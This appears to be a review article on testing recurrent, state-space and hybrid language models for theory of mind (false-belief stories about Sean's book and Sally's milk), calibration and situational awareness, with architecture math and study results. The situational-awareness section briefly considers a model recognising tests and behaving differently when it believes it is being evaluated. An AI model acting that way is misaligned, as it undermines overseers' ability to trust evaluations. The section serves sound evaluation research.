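# Theory-of-mind and self-knowledge tests of state-space and recurrent language models

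## What are recurrent language models, and what do these tests measure?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Most well-known language models are transformers, whose layers use attention to compare each new token (a word or a piece of a word) with stored records of all earlier tokens. A recurrent language model reads one token at a time and keeps information about earlier tokens in a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every step. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are recurrent language models. Hybrid models mix recurrent layers with attention layers.

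Researchers have tested language models for theory of mind (whether a model can work out what a character in a story believes), self-knowledge (whether it can tell what it knows) and situational awareness (whether it can tell what it is and whether someone is testing it). Almost all of the results come from transformers. To understand the few results from other models, readers need to know how a recurrent layer processes text and how testers turn a model's output into a score.

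### Predicting the next token

Transformers, recurrent models and hybrids all learn the same task. Given the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a guess at what comes next. Training runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights, its learned numbers, so as to lower

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the token that actually came next. To generate text, the model picks a token from its predicted distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again.

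This objective contains nothing about people or beliefs, which is why Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the study in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* They reasoned that if a model with no built-in notion of a social agent still handles stories about beliefs, then exposure to language can account for at least some of the ability.

To predict well, a language model needs layers that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Attention and recurrence are two ways of doing this.

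### Attention: store everything and look it up

In an attention layer every token produces three vectors. The key works like a label, the value is the content filed under that label, and the query describes what the current position is looking for. The layer stores the key and the value of each token it has read. Bui, Huang and Ying (2026), in *Kalman Delta Networks*, write the output at position $t$ as

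$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}\, v_i .$$

The product $q_t^\top k_i$ is large when the current query matches the key of token $i$. The softmax (the exponentials and the division by their sum) turns these products into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the stored values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps long vectors from producing extreme weights. If one key matches far better than the others, the output is nearly equal to that token's value, however long ago the token appeared.

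The drawback is that the store grows with every token. Computation grows even faster, so a text twice as long takes four times as much, according to *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) attribute both the strength and the drawback of attention to the fact that it does not compress its context at all.

### Recurrence: keep a summary and rewrite it

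Mamba is the best-known state-space model, a recurrent model whose state follows a linear rule derived from control theory. For each token the layer first updates the state,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t ,$$

and then computes its output from the new state,

$$o_t = C_t h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that reaches the layer for token $t$, and $h_t$ is the state after reading it. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ how the new token enters it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. After the update, the layer has no record of $x_t$ outside the state. Bui and colleagues point out that having to update the state before reading later text makes this difficult, because the later text determines which information is needed.

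In earlier state-space models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same for every token, so the layer could not treat an important word differently from a filler word. Gu and Dao instead computed $B$, $C$ and a step size $\Delta$ from each token, in a way the model learns during training. The step size controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, through $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$. For a state of a single number with $A = -1$, the formulas give $A_t = e^{-\Delta}$ and $B_t = (1 - e^{-\Delta})B$. When $\Delta = 0.01$, the layer keeps 99% of the old state and adds the new token at 1% of full strength. When $\Delta = 5$, it discards more than 99% of the old state and adds the new token at almost full strength.

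The rule for updating the state only multiplies the old state and adds to it, so a computer can process a training text in parallel. The recurrent networks of the 1990s were slow to train at scale because they applied a non-linear function at each update and had to process the text one step at a time.

At the settings in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), one full attention layer needs 512 MiB of memory for a text of 32,000 tokens. The type of recurrent layer used there needs 1.05 MiB at any length. These figures imply that the recurrent layer uses about as much memory as full attention would for 67 tokens, or a short paragraph.

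### Gated DeltaNet, RWKV and xLSTM

Many recent recurrent layers keep their state as a matrix $S$ and use it as a compressed version of the attention store. To file a value $v$ under a key $k$, the layer adds the product $v k^\top$ to the matrix. To look something up, it multiplies the matrix by a query. If $k$ has length one and the matrix holds nothing else, then $(v k^\top)k = v$ and the value comes back intact. With many pairs in the matrix it comes back mixed with whatever sits under similar keys. A matrix has room for only as many fully separate keys as it has dimensions, and after that collisions are unavoidable. (Papers often file these layers under "linear attention", but they are recurrent in the sense used here, since their state has a fixed size.)

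Gated DeltaNet adds a way to correct an entry. Its rule, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

When $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are both one, multiplying both sides by $k_t$, a key of length one, makes the first term vanish and leaves $v_t$ from the second. The new value has therefore replaced the old one under that key, while values under unrelated keys do not change. $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole matrix and can clear it when the subject changes. Bui and colleagues give the example of a person who has moved from Paris to Rome. This decay can weaken the Paris entry, but only the new sentence can replace it with Rome.

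RWKV is an open project whose mechanism has changed between versions. Version 4 kept a vector that faded at fixed rates, and version 6 kept a matrix that faded at rates that depended on the input. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more general form of the DeltaNet correction. In this form, each channel of the state fades at its own rate, and the layer can erase under one key while writing under another.

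xLSTM revives the Long Short-Term Memory, the leading recurrent network before transformers. The old design struggled to revise a stored value when a better one came along, and Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, address this with exponential gates, which let a strong new input outweigh what the cell already holds. They build models from two kinds of block. The mLSTM block has a matrix memory and trains in parallel, whereas the sLSTM block has single-number memory cells that feed back into one another and must run step by step; a model labelled xLSTM[7:1] has seven of the former for each of the latter.

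### Hybrids and their layer ratios

A hybrid model stacks recurrent and attention layers in a fixed pattern. Its attention layers still let it look up any earlier token within their window. Hybrids vary widely in how much they differ from transformers, and the ratio of recurrent to attention layers gives a first indication of the difference.

*Jamba* (2025), by the Jamba Team at AI21 Labs, describes one pattern, in which each block has one attention layer and seven Mamba layers. The larger model, Jamba-1.5-Large, repeats the block nine times, so nine of its 72 layers use attention. On a text of 256,000 tokens, its attention store takes 9 GB, compared with 80 GB for Llama-3.1 70B, a transformer with somewhat fewer active parameters. The team also tried one attention layer to three Mamba layers, saw no substantial difference in performance, and kept the one-to-seven ratio, which needed less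 computation.

Olmo Hybrid is a 7-billion-parameter model that Ai2 built as a close counterpart to its transformer Olmo 3. It has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. According to Ai2, the attention layers are frequent enough to keep information from getting stuck in the recurrent state.

Hybrids are now fairly common among open models. In *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a post on Interconnects, Olmo Hybrid co-author Nathan Lambert lists Qwen 3.5 and its preview Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4. He says the Qwen and Kimi models use Gated DeltaNet and the Nemotron and Granite models use Mamba layers. Bui and colleagues describe Kimi Linear's layer as a variant of Gated DeltaNet in which each key channel fades at its own rate. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes Qwen3-Next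 as pairing Gated DeltaNet with a gated form of attention. Lambert wrote his post in March 2026, when Olmo Hybrid came out, so his list omits newer models.

He also considered closed models such as GPT and Claude. He put the chance that one of the three leading ones is recurrent at about 50%, which he called a total guess. Readers can be sure that a test was run on transformers only if the developer has published the model's architecture.

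### Theory of mind: where will Sean look?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The standard test is the false-belief task. In the version that Wimmer and Perner gave to children in the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original cupboard, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the older children did.

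For language models, the task is a short passage with the last word missing. Trott and colleagues wrote new passages in 2022 so that no model could have been trained on them. One passage describes the following events, in order.

| | False-belief version | True-belief version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sean finishes reading, puts his book in the box and takes a sweater from the basket. | The same. |
| 2 | Anna comes in. | The same. |
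| 3 | Sean goes to the kitchen for some food. | Anna moves the book from the box to the basket while Sean watches. |
| 4 | With Sean out of the room, Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. | Sean goes to the kitchen for some food. |
| 5 | Sean returns and wants to go on reading. | The same. |
| Last sentence | "Sean thinks the book is in the ___" | The same. |
| Correct word | box | basket |

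The book ends up in the basket in both versions, which differ only in whether Sean saw it move. A model that tracks only the book will therefore give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

The sweater is there to mention the basket early, so that the passage names each place exactly twice. In this pair the box comes first and the basket last, and other versions change which place is named first and which is named last. The last sentence either states the belief, as in the table, or only implies it, as in "Sean goes to get the book from the ___". Each story varies in four ways, with two options for each, which gives 16 versions per story and 192 passages across 12 stories. Over the full set, a model that always answers with the most recently named place scores 50%, and so does one that always gives the book's real location.

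The true-belief half matters because a model that always answered with the starting place would get every false-belief passage right without using any information about Sean. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore insist on counting both halves. Another control removes the false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes an example from Ullman, who altered a story in which a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In his version the bag is transparent, so the label no longer misleads anyone.

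 GPT-3.5, a transformer, often passed the original and missed the change, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

People also make mistakes on the task. Trott and colleagues gave one passage each to 1,156 online participants and excluded nearly half, mostly for failing questions about where the object really was. The remaining 613 gave the correct word 82.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% before any exclusions, so the human baseline depends a lot on how researchers decide who paid attention.

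Trott and colleagues note two ways to interpret a model's success on these tests. It may show that the model represents beliefs, which is how researchers often interpret success in infants and animals, or it may show that the task never properly measured belief attribution.

### Self-knowledge and situational awareness

In these tests, self-knowledge means a model's measurable ability to tell what it knows and can do. Using the term this way does not imply that the model has experiences. For example, a tester might ask "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" and then "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that your answer is right?" The correct year is 1869, but one question is weak evidence because an unsure model can guess right. The tester therefore asks many such questions and measures calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives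 80 as its confidence on each of a hundred questions and gets 60 of them right, it is overconfident by 20 points.

The correct answers therefore differ from model to model. A weak model that reports low confidence can be better calibrated than a strong one that reports high confidence, so a comparison between two architectures has to measure accuracy and calibration separately.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. For example, a tester might show the model a request and ask, "Does this come from a person who wants help, or from a test of AI systems?" The tester knows where each request came from and can mark the answer. This question tests only the model's knowledge. To test whether the model uses that knowledge, the tester has to compare its behaviour on requests that look like tests with its behaviour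 on requests that do not.

### Two ways of scoring

One way to score a model is to leave it no room to write anything. The tester feeds in the passage up to the gap and reads off the probabilities of the two candidate words. For Sean's book the score is the log-odds,

$$\log p(\text{box}) - \log p(\text{basket}).$$

If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, the log-odds are $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A positive score counts as the answer "box", which is correct in the false-belief version and wrong in the true-belief version. When a word has several tokens, the tester adds their log probabilities. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also correct each word's probability to exclude longer words that start with it, so the probability of "box" does not include that of "boxes".

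A language model can be sensitive to what a character knows and still answer many of the passages wrongly. Suppose a model's log-odds are 2.0 in the false-belief version and 0.5 in the true-belief version. It prefers "box" both times, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. But its preference for "box" is weaker when Sean has seen the move, which is the right direction. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, call this shift sensitivity. To test for it, they fit two statistical models to the log-odds from all 192 passages, one that includes the character's knowledge and one that leaves it out, and check whether the first fits significantly better.

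Log-odds also don't show how likely either word was. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same score as 0.30 and 0.10, although in the first case the model gave nearly all the probability to other words. Trott and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by also marking the model's most probable next word right or wrong.

That check is a small example of the other method, grading a written answer. The tester asks a question, the model replies in its own words, and a person, a matching rule or another model marks the reply. This method suits models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer requests. In 2026, Trott and colleagues asked their instruction-tuned models direct questions alongside the sentence completions. The method also lets a model reason in writing before it gives its final answer, and it works where a company does not release probabilities.

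A written answer also tests other skills, though. A model may fail because it ignores the requested format or doesn't address the question, and a model without instruction tuning may continue the text with more questions. Comparing the probabilities of possible completions avoids these problems, but it requires access to those probabilities and covers only the words the tester thought of.

The choice also matters for tests of self-knowledge. A tester can measure the model's confidence by the probability it assigns to "1869", or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The two measures can differ, and a model that is well calibrated on one may not be on the other.

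## What should a different architecture change in these tests?

To complete the passage about Sean's book correctly, a language model must connect the book with the box, track who is in the room, update the book's location when Anna moves it, and then give the earlier location, because Sean never saw the move. Transformers and recurrent models have different mechanisms for this, so their designs give some reason to expect certain results.

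### The false-belief task step by step

One way to solve the task is to keep a running record and revise it after every event.

| Event | Is Sean in the room? | Where the book is | Where Sean last saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sean puts the book in the box | yes | box | box |
| Sean goes to the kitchen | no | box | box |
| Anna moves the book | no | basket | box |
| Sean comes back | yes | basket | box |

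In the true-belief version Anna moves the book before Sean leaves, so the last two columns change to "basket" together.

A recurrent model has to work roughly like this because the question comes last. A transformer can put off most of the work until then, find the last event Sean saw that involved the book, and take the book's location from that event.

Either kind of layer can connect the book with the box. Tracking who is in the room and where the book is now requires a running update, because only the latest change matters. Working out where Sean thinks the book is requires recalling information that a later event has replaced.

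A recurrent model can fail at that last step by erasing the location Sean saw. Suppose a Gated DeltaNet layer stores the book's location under a key for "book". When Anna moves the book, the layer writes "basket" under that key and erases "box", as its correction rule is meant to do. To answer the question about Sean, the model needs a separate entry, under something like "book, as Sean saw it", that stays unchanged. It could learn to keep one, since it learns its keys in training and has many layers. But a recurrent model without that entry should answer "basket" in both versions, getting the true-belief passages right and the false-belief passages wrong. A model with a generally poor memory should make mistakes in both. Transformers can also answer with the book's real location, so the pattern would suggest that recurrence is the cause only if it were stronger than in a transformer trained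 on the same text.

### How much can the state hold?

A fixed-size state may be too small for these tests. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) give the model dimensions needed to check this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. At Nvidia, they trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model (a faster successor to Mamba) on the same data, each with about 8 billion parameters.

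The Mamba-2 model has 56 layers. Each has 8,192 channels with 128 state numbers per channel, so the whole state has

$$56 \times 8{,}192 \times 128 \approx 58.7 \text{ million numbers}$$

at any length of text. The transformer has 32 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers for every token, which makes

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 262{,}144 \text{ numbers per token.}$$

The Mamba-2 state and the transformer's store are the same size at 224 tokens. A false-belief passage has about 100 tokens, so at the end of it the Mamba-2 state is more than twice the size of the transformer's store. With 16 state numbers per channel instead of 128, the two would be equal at 28 tokens, and the transformer would store about three and a half times as many numbers as Mamba-2 for the same passage. In a long document of 4,096 tokens, the transformer's store is 18 times the size of even the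 Mamba-2 state with 128 numbers per channel.

For short stories, then, the amount of storage probably matters less than how the model gets at what it has stored.

### Belief tracking by lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a transformer finds the right record. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. Bob might fill one with beer and Carla another with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character could not have known.

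The main model they studied, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and her container next to the drink's mark. When the question names Carla and her container, the same marks reach the last token. Attention uses them to find the matching record and retrieve the drink's mark, "second", which a later attention step uses to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call these two steps the binding lookback and the answer lookback. If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does and the question is about what Bob believes, a visibility lookback brings in information about Carla.

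They tested this by copying internal activations from one story into another. In one experiment, the correct answer was "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in a second story, which had new drinks and the characters in the opposite order. Copying the last token's activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so those activations already contained the word itself. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. These earlier activations contained a pointer to the first drink, and the model followed it in the original story, where the first drink was "beer".

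A pure recurrent model could not copy this procedure directly, because a lookback needs the stored record of a particular earlier token. It could do something similar by storing "coffee" in its state under a key made from the marks for Carla and her container, then using the same key to retrieve it. But it would have to store that entry when it reached "coffee", before the question appeared, and keep later updates from overwriting it. A hybrid could use its attention layers for the lookbacks, but it would need several at different depths, since in Llama-3-70B the visibility lookback happens between layers 24 and 31 and the answer lookback between layers 52 and 56.

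A later study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), suggests that some questions about belief don't need a lookback. It compared asserted beliefs, which are stated in the text ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), with derived beliefs, which the model has to infer from what a character saw. It found that both end up in the same small part of the model's activations, called a value slot. The slot doesn't mark its contents as belief or reality. Changing them affected answers about reality roughly as much as answers about belief, and a separate mechanism at the question selected which of the two the model reported. Asserted beliefs go straight into the slot, while derived beliefs reach it through a lookback. If recurrent models lack lookbacks, their performance should drop more from asserted to derived beliefs than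 a comparable transformer's does.

Steele and colleagues also found that model size matters. In a test where two characters paint a cup and an observer sees only one of them do it, three models with 3 billion parameters failed and three with 7 billion passed. One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which character painted last. If a small recurrent model fails such a test, the reason may be its size rather than its architecture.

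They describe their results as holding across three architectures, but the models they tested (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2) are all transformers. Neither group ran its interventions on a recurrent or hybrid model.

### Limits on copying

Copying tests measure recall on its own. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that any model with a fixed-size state must eventually fail at them. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens there are $D^L$ possible texts of length $L$. A model whose state can take $|S|$ different values can tell apart at most $|S|$ of them, so if all the texts are equally likely, its chance of copying one correctly is at most

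$$\frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

Transformers avoid this because their memory grows with the text. To copy a passage, a transformer can find where the last few tokens appeared before and output the token that followed them.

The proof leaves open whether real models behave this way, so Jelassi and colleagues also trained models to copy random strings. On strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers. When the training strings had at most 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while the transformers' accuracy fell much more gradually. The researchers then gave a phone book to models that other groups had trained on ordinary text and asked for one person's number. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models predicted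 ordinary text better.

Waleffe and colleagues repeated the phone-book test on their 8-billion-parameter models. The transformer was right almost every time up to 4,096 tokens, the length it was trained on. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens, and tripling the training data did not help Mamba-2. Telling the models at the start whose number they would need improved the Mamba models' answers, but they were still less accurate than the transformer.

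The size of the state cannot explain these errors. Even at 16 bits per number, the Mamba-2 state has about 940 million bits, and 500 tokens from this model's vocabulary of 256,000 need only about 9,000. The model had not learned to use that space for exact copies. Its wrong answers often had several digits correct and in the right positions, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory".

An imprecise memory may be good enough for a false-belief passage, because the text is much shorter than 500 tokens and the model only has to choose between "box" and "basket". The limits on copying should matter more in long stories with many objects and similar-sounding places.

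### Limits on tracking changes

Some recurrent models have no advantage over transformers in keeping track of changes, though people often expect them to be good at it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, studied problems such as working out where ball 5 ends up after someone swaps balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. They proved that Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, cannot solve this kind of problem for every length of sequence. Earlier work had proved the same for transformers. Both proofs assume a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that such problems need more sequential steps than a circuit of fixed depth can provide. In their experiments, neither Mamba nor a transformer learned the task with a fixed number of layers, while an old-style recurrent network learned it with one layer.

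The reason lies in the update. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a factor of its own, and that cannot make two numbers change places. Gated DeltaNet mixes numbers together, which makes a swap possible after a small change. Take the key $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. With the original rule at full strength, the old state is multiplied by

$$I - kk^\top = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

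which replaces both numbers with their average. Doubling the correction gives

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps them. Olmo Hybrid uses the doubled version. According to Merrill and colleagues, in the paper on that model, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not.

They also trained small models on three kinds of computer code. The first required tracking as many as 64 swaps, and the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect while the transformer quickly got worse. The second required looking up one entry in a long list, and the transformer and the hybrid stayed perfect while the recurrent model got worse. The third required tracking swaps to find out which entry to look up, and only the hybrid did well.

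A false-belief passage partly has this combined form, because the model must work out which event Sean last saw and then retrieve a place. But it is much easier, because there is only one move and the text states the new place. After "Anna moves the book to the basket", a model does not need to know where the book was before. Even in a long story, it could find the last move that Sean saw and ignore the earlier ones. The proofs apply to stories in which each change depends on the previous state, as when two people trade coins and the text does not say which coins they hold. They therefore give little reason to expect architectures to differ on the standard task.

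Before each state update, Mamba mixes each token with the previous three through a short convolution, which gives it another way to move information. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small Mamba models on a number puzzle and then blocked the relevant connections through the state. The answers barely changed, so the convolution must have been carrying the information. At three tokens per layer, a 56-layer model could in principle pass information across 168 tokens, which is longer than a false-belief passage. A Mamba model that passes the test may therefore not have kept Sean's belief in its state.

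### How answer formats can hide ability

Waleffe and colleagues tested a transformer and Mamba-2 on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This gap could mean that Mamba-2 knew much less.

They then changed the format. In the standard version, the model gets the question with four options and picks a letter. In the cloze version, it gets only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer.

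| Five worked examples, 1.1 trillion training tokens | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter | 46.3% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Cloze | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.2% |

The gap almost disappeared. Waleffe and colleagues concluded that the Mamba models had the same knowledge but had trouble with the format, perhaps because they could not easily connect the content of an option with its letter. More training also helped, and after 3.5 trillion tokens Mamba-2 was only 1.4 points behind on the letter format. A hybrid with four attention layers, trained on the same data, was 3.5 points ahead of the transformer.

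Similarly, in a theory-of-mind test that asks for A or B, a recurrent model could follow the story and still choose the wrong letter. A gap that appears only with lettered options is therefore weak evidence about theory of mind. The sentence completions about Sean's book are closer to the cloze format, so they should be less prone to this problem.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

Differences in training data also complicate most comparisons between published models. Falcon Mamba, a pure recurrent model, has about as many parameters as Olmo 3 and was trained on the same number of tokens, 6 trillion. Merrill and colleagues report that it scored 57% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Olmo 3 scored 75%. The architecture, the choice of training text, or both may explain the gap.

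Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B make a much fairer comparison. They share a tokenizer, and their data and training recipe are closely matched. The attention layers that Ai2 replaced to make the hybrid used a 4,096-token sliding window, which is far longer than a short story needs. On a false-belief passage, every layer of Olmo 3 can therefore look up any earlier word, while only one in four layers of Olmo Hybrid can.

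Some differences remain. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. In a later stage of training, Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size, used slightly different data and merged the results of two runs.

The hybrid also reached the same MMLU accuracy as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens, and after the later stage it scored 81.3% against Olmo 3's 78.2% on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology. A better score on a belief test might therefore come from the hybrid's greater general ability. To show an effect on theory of mind in particular, the hybrid's lead on belief tests would have to be larger than its lead on other tests suggests.

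In June 2026, Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked at where the hybrid's advantage lies. They gave both models the same text and compared the probability each one assigned to the word that actually came next. For token $i$, the difference is

$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i) - \log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i),$$

so a positive number favours the hybrid. The average was 0.0384 for content words such as nouns and verbs, which means that the hybrid gave the correct word about 3.9% more probability. For function words such as "the" and "of" it was 0.0238, or about 2.4%. The advantage nearly disappeared where the text repeated a long phrase from earlier on. Ai2, in *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), suggests that the hybrid's particular strength with content words may be related to the ability of recurrent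 layers to keep track of changes.

Li and Merrill also wrote short tests with filler text of different lengths. In one, a passage gives two people different attributes, and the model must later name the person with a given attribute. The hybrid did better than chance at every distance from 32 to 1,024 tokens. The transformer did worse than chance at some of the middle distances, choosing the wrong name more often than the right one. The hybrid was also better at choosing "he" or "she" for a person mentioned by role, while the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets.

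Both of these models use some attention, but Li and Merrill also compared a transformer, a hybrid and a pure recurrent model, which has no attention. Each had 1 billion parameters, and all three were trained on matched data. On content words that did not repeat an earlier phrase, the hybrid did best, followed by the pure recurrent model. On repeated phrases, the pure recurrent model was worse than both others by 0.10 to 0.20 on the same logarithmic scale.

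The missing word in Sean's story is a content word, and repeating an earlier phrase is not enough to identify which of the two places is correct. On this evidence, a hybrid should do slightly better than its matched transformer. The average advantage was only 0.04, whereas a model that gives "box" three times the probability of "basket" scores log-odds of 1.1. None of the tests involved a character with a false belief, and Li and Merrill did not establish which layers produced the advantage.

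### What to expect from tests of self-knowledge

Theory gives less guidance about self-knowledge, because the proofs about copying and swaps concern what a model can do with the text in its context. If someone asks when the Suez Canal opened, the model has to answer from its weights, and the cloze results suggest that Mamba models and transformers store similar knowledge in their weights.

There is a reason to expect similar calibration as well. If the correct next token has probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the average training loss is

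$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. All of these models train on this loss, so all of them have the same incentive to give accurate probabilities. This says nothing about how well a model will do when a tester asks it to state its confidence as a number. Answer formats also matter here. If a Mamba model cannot connect its answers with the letters A to D, the probabilities it gives to those letters will not reveal how much it knows.

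Architecture should matter more when the question is about something the model has just read. Suppose a tester gives the 8-billion-parameter models a 2,000-token phone book and asks for one of the phone numbers and a confidence rating. The transformer should report near certainty, because it is nearly always right at that length, while Mamba should report low confidence. If Mamba has self-knowledge, its confidence should begin to drop when the phone book reaches around 500 tokens, where its accuracy also begins to drop. A model that has only learned from its training text how confident language models usually sound would not show that drop.

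Situational awareness raises a similar problem. Much of the writing about language models describes transformers, so a recurrent model that relies on it may wrongly say it is a transformer. A transformer could give the same answer for the same reason and be right, so its correct answer is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a recurrent model's.

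## How have recurrent models done on theory-of-mind tests?

There are almost no theory-of-mind results for recurrent or hybrid language models. Searches found no false-belief scores for Mamba or RWKV. The existing work consists of a 2018 study of a small recurrent network trained on false-belief stories, an emotion test that an RWKV model could not complete in 2023, and a 2026 benchmark of 22 models, only one of which is known to be a hybrid.

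### Networks trained on false-belief stories

Before large language models, researchers trained small neural networks on examples of the false-belief task. In 2017, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths started with a memory network, which stores each sentence of a story separately and uses attention to pick out the sentences that match a question. After it failed, they gave each character a separate memory containing only the sentences about events that the character saw. This version, the Multiple Observer model, did better, according to *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018).

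Nematzadeh and colleagues then built a harder test. In a typical false-belief story, Anne and Sally enter a kitchen where the milk is in the fridge, Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. In the true-belief version, Sally stays. A third version extends the false-belief story. After moving the milk, Anne leaves, and Sally comes back and sees it in the pantry, so Anne is wrong about what Sally believes. Each story comes with one of four questions.

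| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The first two questions are controls, taken from psychologists' tests of children. If a network correctly answers where Sally will look but not where the milk is, its answer about Sally may have been luck.

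The only recurrent network among the four in the study was the recurrent entity network (EntNet), which reads a story one sentence at a time and updates 20 memory slots of 100 numbers each. Its state is therefore about 2,000 numbers, compared with nearly 59 million in the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. The fourth network, the relation network, compares every pair of sentences in the story with the question.

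Nematzadeh and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 examples covering all twelve combinations of story and question, once with one episode per story and once with several. They also tested the networks on stories with random sentences added, which the training stories did not have.

| Network | One episode | Several episodes | Several episodes, extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 100% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
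| Multiple Observer | 100% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| EntNet (recurrent) | 100% | 93.7% | 88.6% |
| Relation network | 100% | 94.3% | 76.8% |

All four networks solved the short stories, but none met the standard for success on the long ones, which was a score above 95% on every combination.

EntNet failed only on questions about where the milk was at the beginning, which it answered correctly 74% to 76% of the time. It correctly answered questions about where Sally would look and where Anne thought Sally would look. Nematzadeh and colleagues attribute the errors to recurrence, which favours recent information. In a long story, the beginning can be several episodes back. But poor recall of the starting place is not unique to recurrent networks. The relation network, which has access to every sentence, was right about it only 40% of the time in true-belief stories and 35% in second-order ones.

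EntNet learned to keep a record of where Sally saw the milk, even after the milk was moved, and a state of 2,000 numbers was enough to do this. The memory network kept every sentence but could not pick out the relevant ones. It did worst on the question of where Sally would look in the false-belief stories, answering correctly 17.3% of the time (another passage of the paper gives 5.1%). When Nematzadeh and colleagues cut its memory from 50 sentences to 10, its accuracy rose to 97.5%, because the smaller memory had room for at most two episodes and so contained fewer irrelevant sentences.

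The ranking in the table is less trustworthy than the list of failures. The paper reports an average of 94.3% for the relation network, but if all twelve combinations count equally, its failures would limit that average to 84% even with perfect scores on everything else.

EntNet may have learned a rule about the order of a few stock sentences. In the printed examples, someone leaves the kitchen in the false-belief story and nobody leaves in the true-belief story, so the word "exited" is enough to tell them apart. EntNet's accuracy fell by five points when irrelevant sentences appeared, which suggests that it relied partly on the fixed layout. Steele and colleagues note that in 2019 Le and colleagues found regularities of this kind in early tests and built a new test, ToMi, in response.

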